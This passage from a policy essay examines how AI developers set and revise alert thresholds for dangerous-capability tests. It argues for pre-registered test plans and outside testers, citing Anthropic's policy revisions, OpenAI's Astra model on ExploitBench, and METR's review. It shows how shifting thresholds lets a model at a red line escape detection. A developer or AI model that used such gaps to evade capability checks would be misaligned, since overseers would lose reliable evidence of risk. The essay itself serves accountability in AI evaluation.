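Raising the alert line has a similar effect. If a model solves 17 tasks and the developer then raises the line from 15 to 18, a test with the new line will miss a model at the red line 21% of the time. A developer that always moved the line to just above the latest score would never get an alarm.

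Developers do revise their thresholds as their models approach them. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. The contents of its August risk report list new thresholds for automated research and for novel chemical and biological weapons among the changes since the previous report. Such revisions don't imply bad faith, since a developer can learn from testing that its wording was poor, and Anthropic went on to declare the revised research threshold met. It also keeps a public record of changes. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that without such records outsiders can't easily tell an improvement from a retreat. As a simple safeguard, developers could apply both the old and the new threshold to the next model and publish both results.

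### Fixing the rules and bringing in outsiders

Medical researchers guard against such choices by pre-registering their studies, which means publishing the plan before they collect data. For a red-line test, the plan would name the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts, the alert line and the rule for combining several tests. It would also state the miss rate at the red line and when the developer may repeat a failed run. If publishing the tasks would help attackers or leak the answers, the developer could deposit the plan with an outside body instead.

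After Astra's perfect score, ExploitBench could no longer measure further progress, so OpenAI was right to build a new test, even if a plan called for using ExploitBench. OpenAI could still have set the alert threshold for the new test before running Astra on it.

Outside reviewers reduce the developer's freedom to interpret results in its own favour. Anthropic requires them to have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company, and asks them for public comments within 30 days. It must get a review if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that also approves the reviewers, asks for one, though that review may be private. It must also get one when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and omits information readers need to judge the risk. Because Anthropic has declared this threshold met on the basis of expectation, it isn't obvious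 which model, if any, has crossed it.

METR's calculation of 1.97 is good evidence that outside review is useful, since readers of the public report had learned only that the factor was below 2. But METR was reviewing Anthropic's analysis, and a reviewer who only reads a report can find a wrong calculation or an overconfident sentence, but not a capability that the developer failed to elicit. To find such a capability, outside testers need to test the model itself, with its safeguards off, using tasks the developer hasn't seen. OpenAI planned to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test Astra's capabilities, although it chose the organisations itself.
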